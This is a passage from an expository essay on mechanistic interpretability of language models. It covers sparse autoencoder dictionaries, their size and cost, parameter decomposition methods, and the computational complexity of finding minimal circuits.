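The piecewise view depends most on its third prediction, that features hardly affect each other, but this prediction seems to be the least tested of the three. A direct test would be to remove two features separately and then together, and check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

Bhalla and colleagues measured something related but easier, which is whether features tend to be active together. They set s to 1 for an active feature and −1 for an inactive one, and modelled the probability of each combination as

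p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here h accounts for how often each feature is active by itself, and J measures the direct link between two features. If J is 0, the two features are independent once the model has accounted for their links with other features. If two features are each active half the time and J is 1, they are about seven times as likely to match (both on or both off) as to differ. If J is negative, they tend not to be active together.

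The researchers examined nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The links were clear within each family and weak between families, roughly as expected if the families are semi-independent pieces. The same method also found a family nobody had looked for, which represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. But the researchers had chosen the nine features because they belonged to three known families, and the formula has no term for sets of three or more features. Features can also interact strongly even if they are rarely active together.

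There is some evidence that the pieces' effects interact. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, a small step from Monday towards Tuesday changed almost nothing, while an equal step midway changed a lot, so the effect of adding some "Tuesday" depended on how much was already there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that when researchers disable one of a model's attention heads, later parts can partly make up for the loss. The extent varies between inputs, so an account of the head alone won't predict what happens without it.

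These examples don't show whether each feature interacts strongly with only a few others, as a readable explanation would require.

### Several valid decompositions

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a model may have several correct decompositions, as a map can have several correct grids. A house 3 km east and 4 km north of a station is also 4.95 km north-east and 0.71 km north-west of it, and both descriptions give the same location. Bhalla and colleagues make this argument about manifolds. Many sets of directions can cover the same circle, so two SAEs may give different but equally valid lists of directions.

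Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but the unstable features from one run spanned much the same part of the activation space as those from another. In a simulation, the researchers placed 80 invented features in general positions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. They also found the plane, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that the simulation shows how instability can arise but doesn't prove that it always arises this way. In GPT-2, the shared region's effective dimension is also about 60 percent of the whole space's, so finding that region again is much weaker evidence than finding the same features again.

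The comparison with maps is also limited, because an exact formula converts one grid into the other, while no such formula exists for two SAEs that each leave out part of the activations. Paulo and Belrose found that unshared features usually had no clear relation in meaning to their partners. They recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

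Hu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Leask and colleagues' results. They write that because SAE features aren't a unique decomposition, "as mechanisms, they are underdetermined". They make the point only in passing, but the rest of their paper explains what more researchers would need to show. Finding a feature shows that some information is present. If changing the feature changes the output, the feature matters, but several accounts of what it does may still fit. Researchers then have to test predictions on which those accounts differ.

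They also suggest looking for whatever stays the same across runs of the method, which may be a group of features or the steps of a circuit rather than a single feature. Neurons always stay the same across runs because the model's files define them, which is one attraction of Cammarata's proposal to return to them. But a neuron can interact with thousands of others.

For many purposes, having several decompositions is not a problem. Someone who wants to know why a model wrote "Potter" can use any dictionary that gives a tested answer. Having several is more of a problem for someone who wants to show that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, because a feature missing from one dictionary may be present in another.

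## How large a full decomposition is compared with the model

Researchers who divide a model into features usually end up with more numbers than they started with. In the one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, each of the 512 neurons has 128 input weights and 128 output weights, so their layer has 131,072 weights. The dictionary that the researchers examined most closely has 4,096 features. Each feature needs 512 numbers to give its direction and another 512 to detect when it is active, so the dictionary has about 4.2 million numbers, 32 times as many as the layer has weights.

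The largest dictionary in the same study has 131,072 features, as many as the layer has weights, and contains about 134 million numbers. Even that one seemed incomplete, because each time the researchers enlarged the dictionary, they found more features and rarer ones.

The ratio doesn't improve just because a model is larger. Anthropic gives the example of a layer with 10,000 neurons, for which a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would hold about 20 billion numbers. If that layer had the same proportions as the small one, it would have 50 million weights, so the dictionary would be 400 times the size of the layer.

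However, the weights determine what the layer computes, while a dictionary helps people interpret the results. Like an encyclopaedia, it can be useful even if nobody reads all of it.

### Reading the labels

People would read a label for each feature rather than its numbers. The table assumes ten words per label and the full-time reader from the earlier sections.

| Dictionary | Features | Reading time |
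|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, 2023 | 4,096 | Under 3 hours |
| One-layer model, largest, 2023 | 131,072 | 11 working days |
| GPT-4, one layer, 2024 | 16 million | 5 years |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer, 2024 | 34 million | 11 years |

The last row describes the dictionary that Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features comes from. If a model had 100 layers and each needed its own 34 million labels, reading all the labels would take over 1,100 years.

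Later studies have often used far smaller dictionaries, such as the ones with 16,384 to 131,000 features in the 2025 and 2026 stability tests, but that doesn't mean so few features are enough to decompose a model fully.

Some of the length comes from features that are nearly the same. One of Anthropic's larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. The researchers hadn't expected this, but they think the model may make some of these distinctions itself. If it stored "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add its predictions for words that tend to follow "the" to its predictions for words common in physics. A feature for "the" in physics can give a higher probability to "gauge" or "Lagrangian" as the next word. A reader could still describe the hundred features with one general description and a list of subjects.

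### One input at a time

An account of a single input can be short even when the dictionary is enormous. Suppose 100 of 16 million features are active when the model reads a particular word. The number of bits needed to name them is the logarithm of the number of possible sets of 100:

log₂ C(16,000,000, 100) ≈ 1,870

Listing the 100 features in order would take about 2,390 bits, but their order doesn't matter, which saves over 500 bits. Recording each feature's strength with 8 bits adds 800. If the layer has 10,000 activations of two bytes each, the complete list takes about one-sixtieth as many bits as the activations, although it leaves out the reconstruction error.

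If each label is ten words long, the reader needs four minutes to read the labels of the 100 features for one word of the text. A 500-word text would take 33 hours, so the reader has to know which words to look at.

Making the dictionary larger hardly lengthens the list. Doubling it to 32 million features adds one bit for each active feature, or 100 bits in all. The list can even get shorter, because fewer features need to be active when each is more specific. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for each of the 8 billion sets of activations on which Anthropic trained its autoencoders. Naming one would take only 33 bits, but the labels would take almost 2,700 years to read and would explain nothing that the examples didn't.

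### The dictionary with the shortest total

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed MDL-SAEs in 2024 to avoid this extreme. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle behind the two-part code. Researchers choose the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, rather than the one with the fewest active features.

Their test used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A simplified version shows which dictionaries score best under the principle. Suppose each image has 784 pixels, about 150 of them black. A dictionary could contain all 60,000 images, and 16 bits would be enough to identify one. It could instead contain only single pixels, which need no description, but listing the black ones would take about 550 bits per image. Or it could contain 500 pen strokes, with each image described by ten strokes and 100 bits of corrections.

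| Entries | Dictionary | Naming the parts | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 47.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 48.0 |
| Pen strokes | 0.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Single pixels | 0 | 32.8 | 0 | 32.8 |

The table's figures are in millions of bits and cover all 60,000 images. The figures for strokes are invented, but an intermediate size also worked best in the real experiment, where features for substantial line segments gave a better description than memorised digits or small fragments.

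It isn't clear that this works for language. In 2023 Anthropic looked for a similar measure that would add up the information in the autoencoder and the data, but the total didn't generally match the researchers' impression of how interpretable the features were. A dictionary with hundreds of features active at once could leave so little error to correct that its total was lower than that of a sparser dictionary, which a person would probably prefer.

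### What the reconstruction error costs

Researchers can measure how much a dictionary leaves out by replacing the model's true activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which usually makes the model's predictions worse. With Anthropic's 4,096-feature dictionary, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose 21 percent as much as it would have if the researchers had switched the layer off. They describe this as recovering 79 percent of the loss. With 131,072 features, they recovered 94.5 percent. They warn that these percentages may mislead, since they expect each further improvement to take more and more features.

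The percentages also look good because switching off a layer is a poor baseline. A stricter test compares the model containing the replacement with an earlier stage of the original model's training. Because loss falls during training, researchers can find the point at which the original model's loss equalled that of the model with the replacement. The share of training compute used by that point is called the "pretraining compute recovered".

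The two scales can give very different results. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a loss of 2.71 for the original model and 3.02 for one simplified version. A model that gave every item in the 50,277-item vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.83, so on the first scale the simplified version recovers 96 percent of the original model's improvement over that baseline. On the second scale, it does only as well as the original model did after 8 percent of its training.

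OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 would take five years to read, but it recovered only 10 percent of the training compute. This means that when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the activations of one layer, GPT-4 predicted text no better than it had a tenth of the way through training. A full explanation would have to replace every layer, and the errors could accumulate. Few studies report the share of training compute recovered, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cautions that comparing it across models assumes they used their training compute about equally well.

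### Dividing the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and a list of them leaves open how the weights produced them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore divided the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for components that meet three requirements:

- faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights
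- minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input
- simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible

A decomposition has to meet all the requirements at once. A single component containing the whole network would be faithful, and no input would need more than one, but it wouldn't be simple. If each weight were its own component, the components would be simple, but every input would need a huge number of them. Faithfulness here is also stricter than matching the model's outputs, because two networks with different weights can behave the same way.

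Braun and colleagues use the fact that the sky is blue as an example of what they hope to find. A network might store this fact across several neurons in several layers. If it uses one mechanism to do so, there should be a single component that researchers can remove without affecting the network's answers about anything else.

To find such components, the method first uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output for a particular input, because there are far too many combinations to test them all. It then runs the network with only the components that matter most and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Other terms in the training loss keep the sum of the components close to the original weights and penalise complicated ones.

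Complexity here mostly means rank. The simplest component of a weight matrix has rank one and works like a multiplication table, in which each entry is the product of a row heading and a column heading. A table with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but its 3,840 headings are enough to calculate them all. A more complicated matrix is a sum of several such tables, and its rank is the smallest number of tables that add up to it.

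Braun and colleagues tried the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. The first was Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, where the method found one component for each invented feature, even though the features overlapped. The second network computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions across more than one layer. In both, the method separated the functions with a small error.

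The components took up too much memory for the method to be used on anything much larger. Each was a complete set of weights, so 1,000 components needed 1,000 times as much memory as the network. A successor called stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the memory needed by using rank-one pieces, each confined to one weight matrix. It also trained a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input, and tested the predictions by weakening the other pieces at random. Researchers applied it to toy models and to one layer of GPT-2, but not to a whole language model.

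### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The researchers divided only the 28 million weights that do the model's internal computing, not those that convert words to and from numbers. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses a stricter test of which pieces an input doesn't need. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage.

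The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. It used an average of 205 for each word or part of a word, and specifying which 205 of the 10,000 takes about 1,440 bits. If each piece had a ten-word label, someone could read all 10,000 labels in under seven hours.

The full decomposition is not much more compact than the model. Each piece has either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the pieces in use have between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with 28 million original weights. The second layer is an exception because it uses only 848 pieces, which together have about a third as many numbers as the layer has weights.

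That layer also has a fairly short account of attention, which matches each word against earlier ones to determine which of them the model draws on. Fifteen pieces help represent the current word for this matching, and 48 help represent the earlier words. One piece responds to forms of "to be", and another to "it". The two groups form only 720 possible pairs, although the two matrices behind them have 1.2 million weights. At 20 words per pair, a reader could get through descriptions of all the pairs in an hour. The descriptions would have to be quite dense, because a pair's effect can depend on the distance between the words and differs among the layer's six attention heads.

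The count of numbers in a decomposition is only a rough guide to its length in bits, since some numbers need more precision than others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that a rounding error in a piece does harm each time the model uses that piece. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a piece that the model uses four times as often needs one more bit for each of its numbers. This is part of the reason VPD penalizes frequently used pieces. The penalty also encourages VPD to separate two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one piece.

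A self-contained explanation would also have to include the network that predicts which pieces are necessary. This network takes in 27,648 activations, works with 2,048 numbers at a time and outputs a prediction for each of the 38,912 pieces. If it uses ordinary matrices for its input and output, those two matrices alone have about 136 million weights, twice as many as the language model.

### A number that stops growing

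VPD's most encouraging result is that the number of pieces in use hardly depended on the number allowed. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, two times and four times the original allowance, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once in a million tokens each time. With two methods that decompose activations, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the allowance.

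The difference comes from the test with the adversary. Suppose a method replaces one mechanism with 100 specialised copies and marks only one as necessary for each input. That copy alone would give the right output, so a method that checks only the chosen copy would accept all 100. But the adversary may leave any of the other 99 switched on, and their contributions would make the output far too large, so the copies fail the test.

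If the number of pieces really levels off, it is a property of the model rather than the researchers' choice. The small model has about one piece in use for every 2,800 decomposed weights. At the same rate, a model with a trillion weights would have about 350 million pieces, and reading their labels would take almost 120 years. This extrapolation is rough, because the number of pieces varies even among the small model's four layers, from 848 to 3,709.

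### What the short version loses

The decomposition reproduces the model well when all the pieces are switched on, but much less well when only the necessary ones are.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece marked as at all necessary | 2.94 | 12% |
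| Only pieces marked as more than half necessary | 3.02 | 8% |

The average of 205 pieces per input belongs to the fourth row, so these short accounts describe a model about as good as the original was after 12 percent of its training. This result is slightly better than OpenAI's for GPT-4 and covers every layer instead of one, but the model is far smaller than GPT-4.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that training could easily have made the fourth row almost perfect. The researchers chose not to train for it because pieces tailored to each input could achieve the same score without describing the model's mechanisms. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves most of the model's training unaccounted for in the version people would read.

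The adversary also finds serious failures when it can search for longer. The divergence between the original model's predictions and the damaged model's was 0.8 after 20 steps and 40 after 320, even though the adversary could remove only pieces that the method had marked as unnecessary. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack. In a model with superposition, each unused mechanism adds a little noise, and most of the noise cancels out. An adversary that removes only the mechanisms with negative noise can make the remaining noise add up, but nobody would remove that combination in practice.

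They think higher resistance is possible but aren't sure how much is enough. This affects whether short explanations can be combined into a long one. If a piece is unnecessary for one sentence only because certain other pieces are present, someone who combines accounts of many sentences may get a false picture of the whole model.

### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one weight matrix in each of three larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Their method ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the activations and switches the piece on only when that feature is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD evaluates its pieces mainly by the model's final output, which may be many layers away.

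To test whether the pieces made sense, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, the language model chose correctly 62 percent of the time with the new method's pieces and 20 percent with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD's pieces also overlapped far more. Adding the new training signal to VPD helped, but it still did worse than the new method. So VPD's good results on a four-layer model don't seem to carry over easily to deeper ones.

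The new decompositions are much larger than the matrices they describe. For GPT-2, Cao and colleagues used 24,576 pieces to describe a matrix with 2.4 million weights. Each piece has 3,840 numbers, so together they have about 94 million, roughly 40 times as many as the matrix. On average, only 32 pieces are active at once, so the explanation for a single input is still short.

Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement that unused pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. That requirement stops VPD from splitting a mechanism into ever more copies, so without it they might well have found more pieces if they had allowed more. So far, researchers have seen the number of pieces level off only in very small models.

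## How much work it takes to find a decomposition

Even if a model has a short explanation, finding it may take more work than anyone can do. Researchers can estimate the computers, storage and money needed to train and label a dictionary. But a search for the smallest possible explanation can involve so many candidates that no budget would be enough without a mathematical shortcut.

### Training the dictionaries

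In 2024 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of the two smaller models, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and a few layers of a larger one. Training them took more than 20 percent of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) says this was about 15 percent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B.

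The SAEs contain hundreds of billions of numbers, many times more than the models they describe. Training them still took less compute than training the 9-billion-weight model because each SAE was trained on only 4 to 16 billion tokens, while language models are trained on trillions.

An SAE learns from activations, so researchers first have to run the model on all that text and save the results. For one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, roughly 200 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again.

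The computing needed for one SAE is roughly proportional to

activations per token × features × tokens

The smallest dictionaries in the release have about 16,000 features and were trained on 4 billion tokens, while the largest have a million features and were trained on 16 billion. At the same point in a model, the largest therefore take about 256 times as much computing to train. A full set of dictionaries takes more computing for a larger model because the model has more layers and more activations in each. Doubling both would quadruple the computing, even with the same number of features per layer.

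These figures allow a rough estimate of the computation needed for a much more detailed decomposition. At the speed that Lieberum and colleagues report, a dictionary with 131,000 features takes about a day to train on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Anthropic's dictionary for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, about 260 times as many. Training one that size for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers would take the eight chips about 30 years, or 2,900 chips about a month. A large AI company could afford that, but few universities could. It would probably take even more computation than this, since larger dictionaries need more text. Nobody knows how much a dictionary that leaves out almost nothing would take, because even OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 left out a great deal.

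Later releases cover more models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five models with up to 27 billion weights. To build it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 544 dictionaries covering every layer of seven models, but none of the dictionaries has more than about 128,000 features.

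A university can run smaller projects. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained 36 SAEs for each of several models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using 150 million tokens and between one and six graphics processors. The choice of text also affects who can repeat the work. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a public collection, whereas *Qwen-Scope* used proprietary text.

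Training a dictionary on less text seems to do little harm by the usual measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries for the same model trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. In one comparison, the larger amount raised the share of the loss recovered from 98.4 to 98.9 percent and the label score from 0.852 to 0.866. But according to the paper's subtitle, dictionaries can work equally well without containing the same features.

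Averages like these also give little information about rare features. If Olah comes up once in a hundred million tokens, as he guesses, he might appear 80 times in the data for an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, but would probably never appear in the data for one trained on 5 million.

### Labelling the features

The cost of labelling depends on how much text the labelling model processes. If it processes 20 passages of 50 tokens to propose a label and another 20 to test it, the total with instructions and answers might be 3,000 tokens per feature. Labelling a layer with 34 million features would then take about 100 billion tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $100,000 for one layer and $10 million for 100 layers.

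Describing the interactions between features could cost far more. If each feature interacts with ten others, describing the 170 million interacting pairs in a layer at the same price would cost about $500,000. Describing every possible pair would cost $1.7 trillion. So both the machine that writes the explanation and the person who reads it need the pieces to be semi-independent. The machine would also need a cheap way to tell which pairs matter.

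Rare features are difficult to label even with unlimited money. If a feature is active once in every 100 million tokens, finding 40 passages where it is active requires searching about 4 billion tokens.

### Searches that no computer can finish

Suppose a model has 100 components and researchers want the smallest circuit that reproduces one of its behaviours. Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible circuits. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. A thousand such computers could handle only about ten more components in the same time.

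A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. There are about 10^158 ways to order 100 names, but a computer can alphabetise them in a few hundred comparisons. Complexity theorists study which problems have shortcuts like this. They count a method as quick if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts believe none exists, though they haven't proved it. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Some problems seem harder still, because even checking a proposed solution requires a hard search.

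*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies this theory to simple layered networks, which also form part of every transformer. It treats each neuron as a component and distinguishes circuits that must work only on given inputs from circuits that must work on every input.

| What researchers ask for | On given inputs | On every input |
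|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the same output by itself | NP-complete | Harder than NP |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that carries over another input's output when its activations are copied | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every circuit for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A set that gives the same output, with one neuron known to be essential | Quick | Unknown |
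| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not another | Quick | Unknown |

The first result comes from turning another hard problem into a search for a circuit. Suppose someone wants to know whether a large party includes ten guests who all know each other. They can build a network with an input neuron, a neuron for each guest, and a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other. A pair's neuron turns on only if both guests' neurons are on. The output neuron turns on only if at least 45 of the pair neurons are on, because ten people form 45 pairs.

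A circuit of at most 57 neurons that still turns the output on must contain the input, the output, 45 pairs and at least ten guests. Those minimums add up to 57, so it contains exactly ten guests, who must all know each other. A quick method for finding small circuits would therefore quickly find groups of mutual acquaintances of any given size, which is an NP-hard problem. The network has only four layers, so keeping models shallow doesn't make the search easy.

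Asking for a circuit that works on every input makes the problem harder. With 100 yes/no inputs, testing one circuit by brute force means running it on 10^30 combinations, and there may be 10^30 circuits to test. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the problem of finding a circuit for given inputs into a standard logic problem, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. The problem of finding one for every input has no such translation if complexity theorists' usual assumptions are right.

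### Settling for nearly the smallest

A reader rarely needs the smallest circuit, since one with 15 components may be almost as easy to understand as one with 12. But for most of the hard queries in the table, Adolfi and colleagues prove that quick methods can't guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within every percentage of its size that a researcher might choose. They also rule out several kinds of method that would be right only most of the time. These results alone don't exclude a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

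Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a circuit generally remains hard even when researchers limit the circuit's size, the number of layers and the size of the weights. For example, a network with a million neurons has about 3 × 10^53 possible sets of ten neurons.

Other restrictions do reduce the work. Suppose researchers suspect that 20 particular neurons affect the output on one input, and want to know whether removing any combination of them would change it. There are only about a million combinations, so a computer can test them all, however large the rest of the network is.

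Researchers can also settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, the one in the table with one essential neuron, which takes very few tests to find. For example, they might put 100 components in a fixed order, knowing that the behaviour survives when they remove none and fails when they remove all. They test removing the first 50, then the first 25 or 75 depending on the result, and so on. After about seven tests, they have a circuit that works and a component whose removal breaks it. However, the circuit may include dozens of other components that do nothing.

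### Models that are easier to explain

How hard it is to find an explanation also depends on the type of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three types that sort inputs into two classes. It covers explanations based on the inputs behind a decision rather than the components inside the model. One of the three types, decision diagrams, includes ordinary decision trees. #P-complete is the equivalent of NP-complete for counting problems, and theorists generally consider #P-complete problems even harder.

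| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Quick | Harder than NP |
| How many ways of filling in the other inputs give a yes? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision tree's answer, someone can go through the endpoints that give the opposite answer and count how many inputs would have to differ. A linear model adds up a score for each input, so the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision consists of those that contribute most to it. If a bank accepts anyone with at least five points and gives five for a steady income, income alone guarantees acceptance, provided that nothing else subtracts points. A neural network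 has neither a short list of endpoints nor a simple sum. The results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, but neither of those two is easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity captures everything people mean by interpretability.

A model's structure can also let researchers check every possible input without running the model on each one. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied a tree-based classifier for handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to give the same predictions as all 16. Simas compared the tree's endpoints and showed that matching the predictions on all of the more than four billion possible images requires 15 blocks. An explanation using only 11 blocks could therefore pass every test and still leave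 out four that mattered.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that provably finds the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction, for networks that process each input separately and add up the results. In a standard network, finding this set can take exponentially many checks, each of them NP-hard. In an additive network, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, after some preparatory work on each input's small network. But a purely additive model can't learn that "not" reverses the meaning of "good", so this method won't work on a language model as it stands.

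Guaranteed explanations of inputs are also becoming faster to compute for other networks. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed by 90 percent on one set of images and the size of the explanations by 38 percent on another. They also applied their method to transformers.

### Searching without a guarantee

Methods used on language models avoid the full search. One method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, tests components one at a time and removes each one that makes little difference. For 100 components, this takes about 100 tests. The result can depend on the order in which the components are tested. Suppose a behaviour occurs if component A is on, or if 50 other components are all on together. If the method removes A first, it leaves a circuit of 50 components, although A alone would have been enough.

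Researchers can save more time by using gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. They run the model on two inputs, such as one sentence with the right name and one with the wrong name, and calculate

score = (a′ − a) × gradient

Here a is the signal through a connection on the first input, a′ is the signal on the second, and the gradient is how fast the output changes with the signal through the connection. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the connections. Researchers then keep the connections with scores furthest from zero.

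A gradient describes very small changes, so the estimate can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose two connections each carry a signal of 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1. A small change in either signal leaves the output at 1, so both connections score zero. Researchers then discard both, which reduces the output to zero. If they had tested removing the connections one at a time, they would have kept one of them.

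A third method learns a mask. Each connection gets a number between 0 and 1 that scales its signal, and training adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

mismatch with the model + λ × sum of the mask values

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, researchers round each number to 0 or 1. This method accounts for combinations of connections that scoring each one separately misses, and it can handle a very large number of them. But it may settle on a circuit that no small adjustment improves, even when a completely different one is smaller. Adversarial parameter decomposition avoids the full search in a similar way.

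None of these methods guarantees the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how much "minimal" can vary. A network has two yes/no inputs, x and y, and six parts, and it outputs yes when an odd number of the parts are on. Part 1 copies y, parts 2 and 3 copy x, parts 4 and 5 are on when x and y differ, and part 6 is always off. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the output always equals y.

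| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| Parts 1 to 5 | Removing at least one particular part breaks it |
| Parts 1 to 3 | Removing any single part breaks it |
| Parts 2 and 4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| Part 1 | No working circuit has fewer parts |

Researchers can get the guarantee in the second row by repeatedly going through the circuit and removing parts until they can't remove any single part without breaking it. For 100 components, this takes at most about 5,000 tests. If adding parts never breaks a working circuit, the same procedure also gives the guarantee in the third row. That condition fails here because adding part 2 to part 1 changes the output.

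The usual methods also test circuits only on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every input in a range. In their experiments on image networks, extremely small changes to the input could make circuits from sampling-based methods disagree with the model. These proofs take a lot of computation, and the networks were standard test cases for verification software, far simpler than language models.

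### Worst cases and trained models

The hardness results show that no quick method works for every network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no quick solutions. But the proofs use networks designed to be difficult, such as the one that finds guests who know each other, and training may rarely produce similar networks.

Training is an example of a problem that is hard in theory but manageable in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. In *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026) prove that training is NP-hard even for a network with one output neuron, no hidden layers and weights that are all 0 or 1. Developers nevertheless train networks with up to trillions of weights.

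The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Developers don't need the best possible weights, and they can measure how well a network predicts text. But researchers who have found a circuit can't easily tell how much larger it is than the smallest one, or whether it fails on inputs they haven't tried.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite studies in which automated methods found circuits that didn't match the model, included unnecessary parts or varied greatly in quality between tasks. Their explanation is that removing components one at a time is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look good in tests despite these faults. This is plausible, but the same failures could come from poor methods applied to fairly easy problems. Researchers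 could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing the methods with an exhaustive search on small trained networks, since a network with 30 components has only about a billion possible circuits.

Trained networks may also be easier to search because they contain several circuits for the same behaviour, which makes a quick method more likely to find one. But researchers then have competing explanations and no obvious way to choose between them.

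The 16 neurons in ARC's 432-weight network form only 65,536 possible circuits. A computer could test them all quickly, but ARC still can't explain the network, and an exhaustive search wouldn't explain it either.

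## How small the explanation of a single behaviour can be made

ARC wants to explain everything its 432-weight network does. People who use a language model more often want to know why it gave one answer or how it does one task, and the theorems allow such explanations to be short. Researchers have developed two main ways to get them. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how an existing model arrived at one word of its output. OpenAI has trained new models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each behaviour depends on only a few connections.

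### A stand-in for the model

A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. Researchers can use SAEs to list the features before and after a layer of neurons, but the lists don't show which earlier features led to which later ones. A transcoder is a network like an SAE that learns to predict the layer's output from its input. Researchers can replace the neurons with a transcoder and follow the connections from feature to feature.

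In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃

Here a₁ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer 1, and D₁ converts them into contributions to layer 3. Training rewards accurate predictions and few active features.

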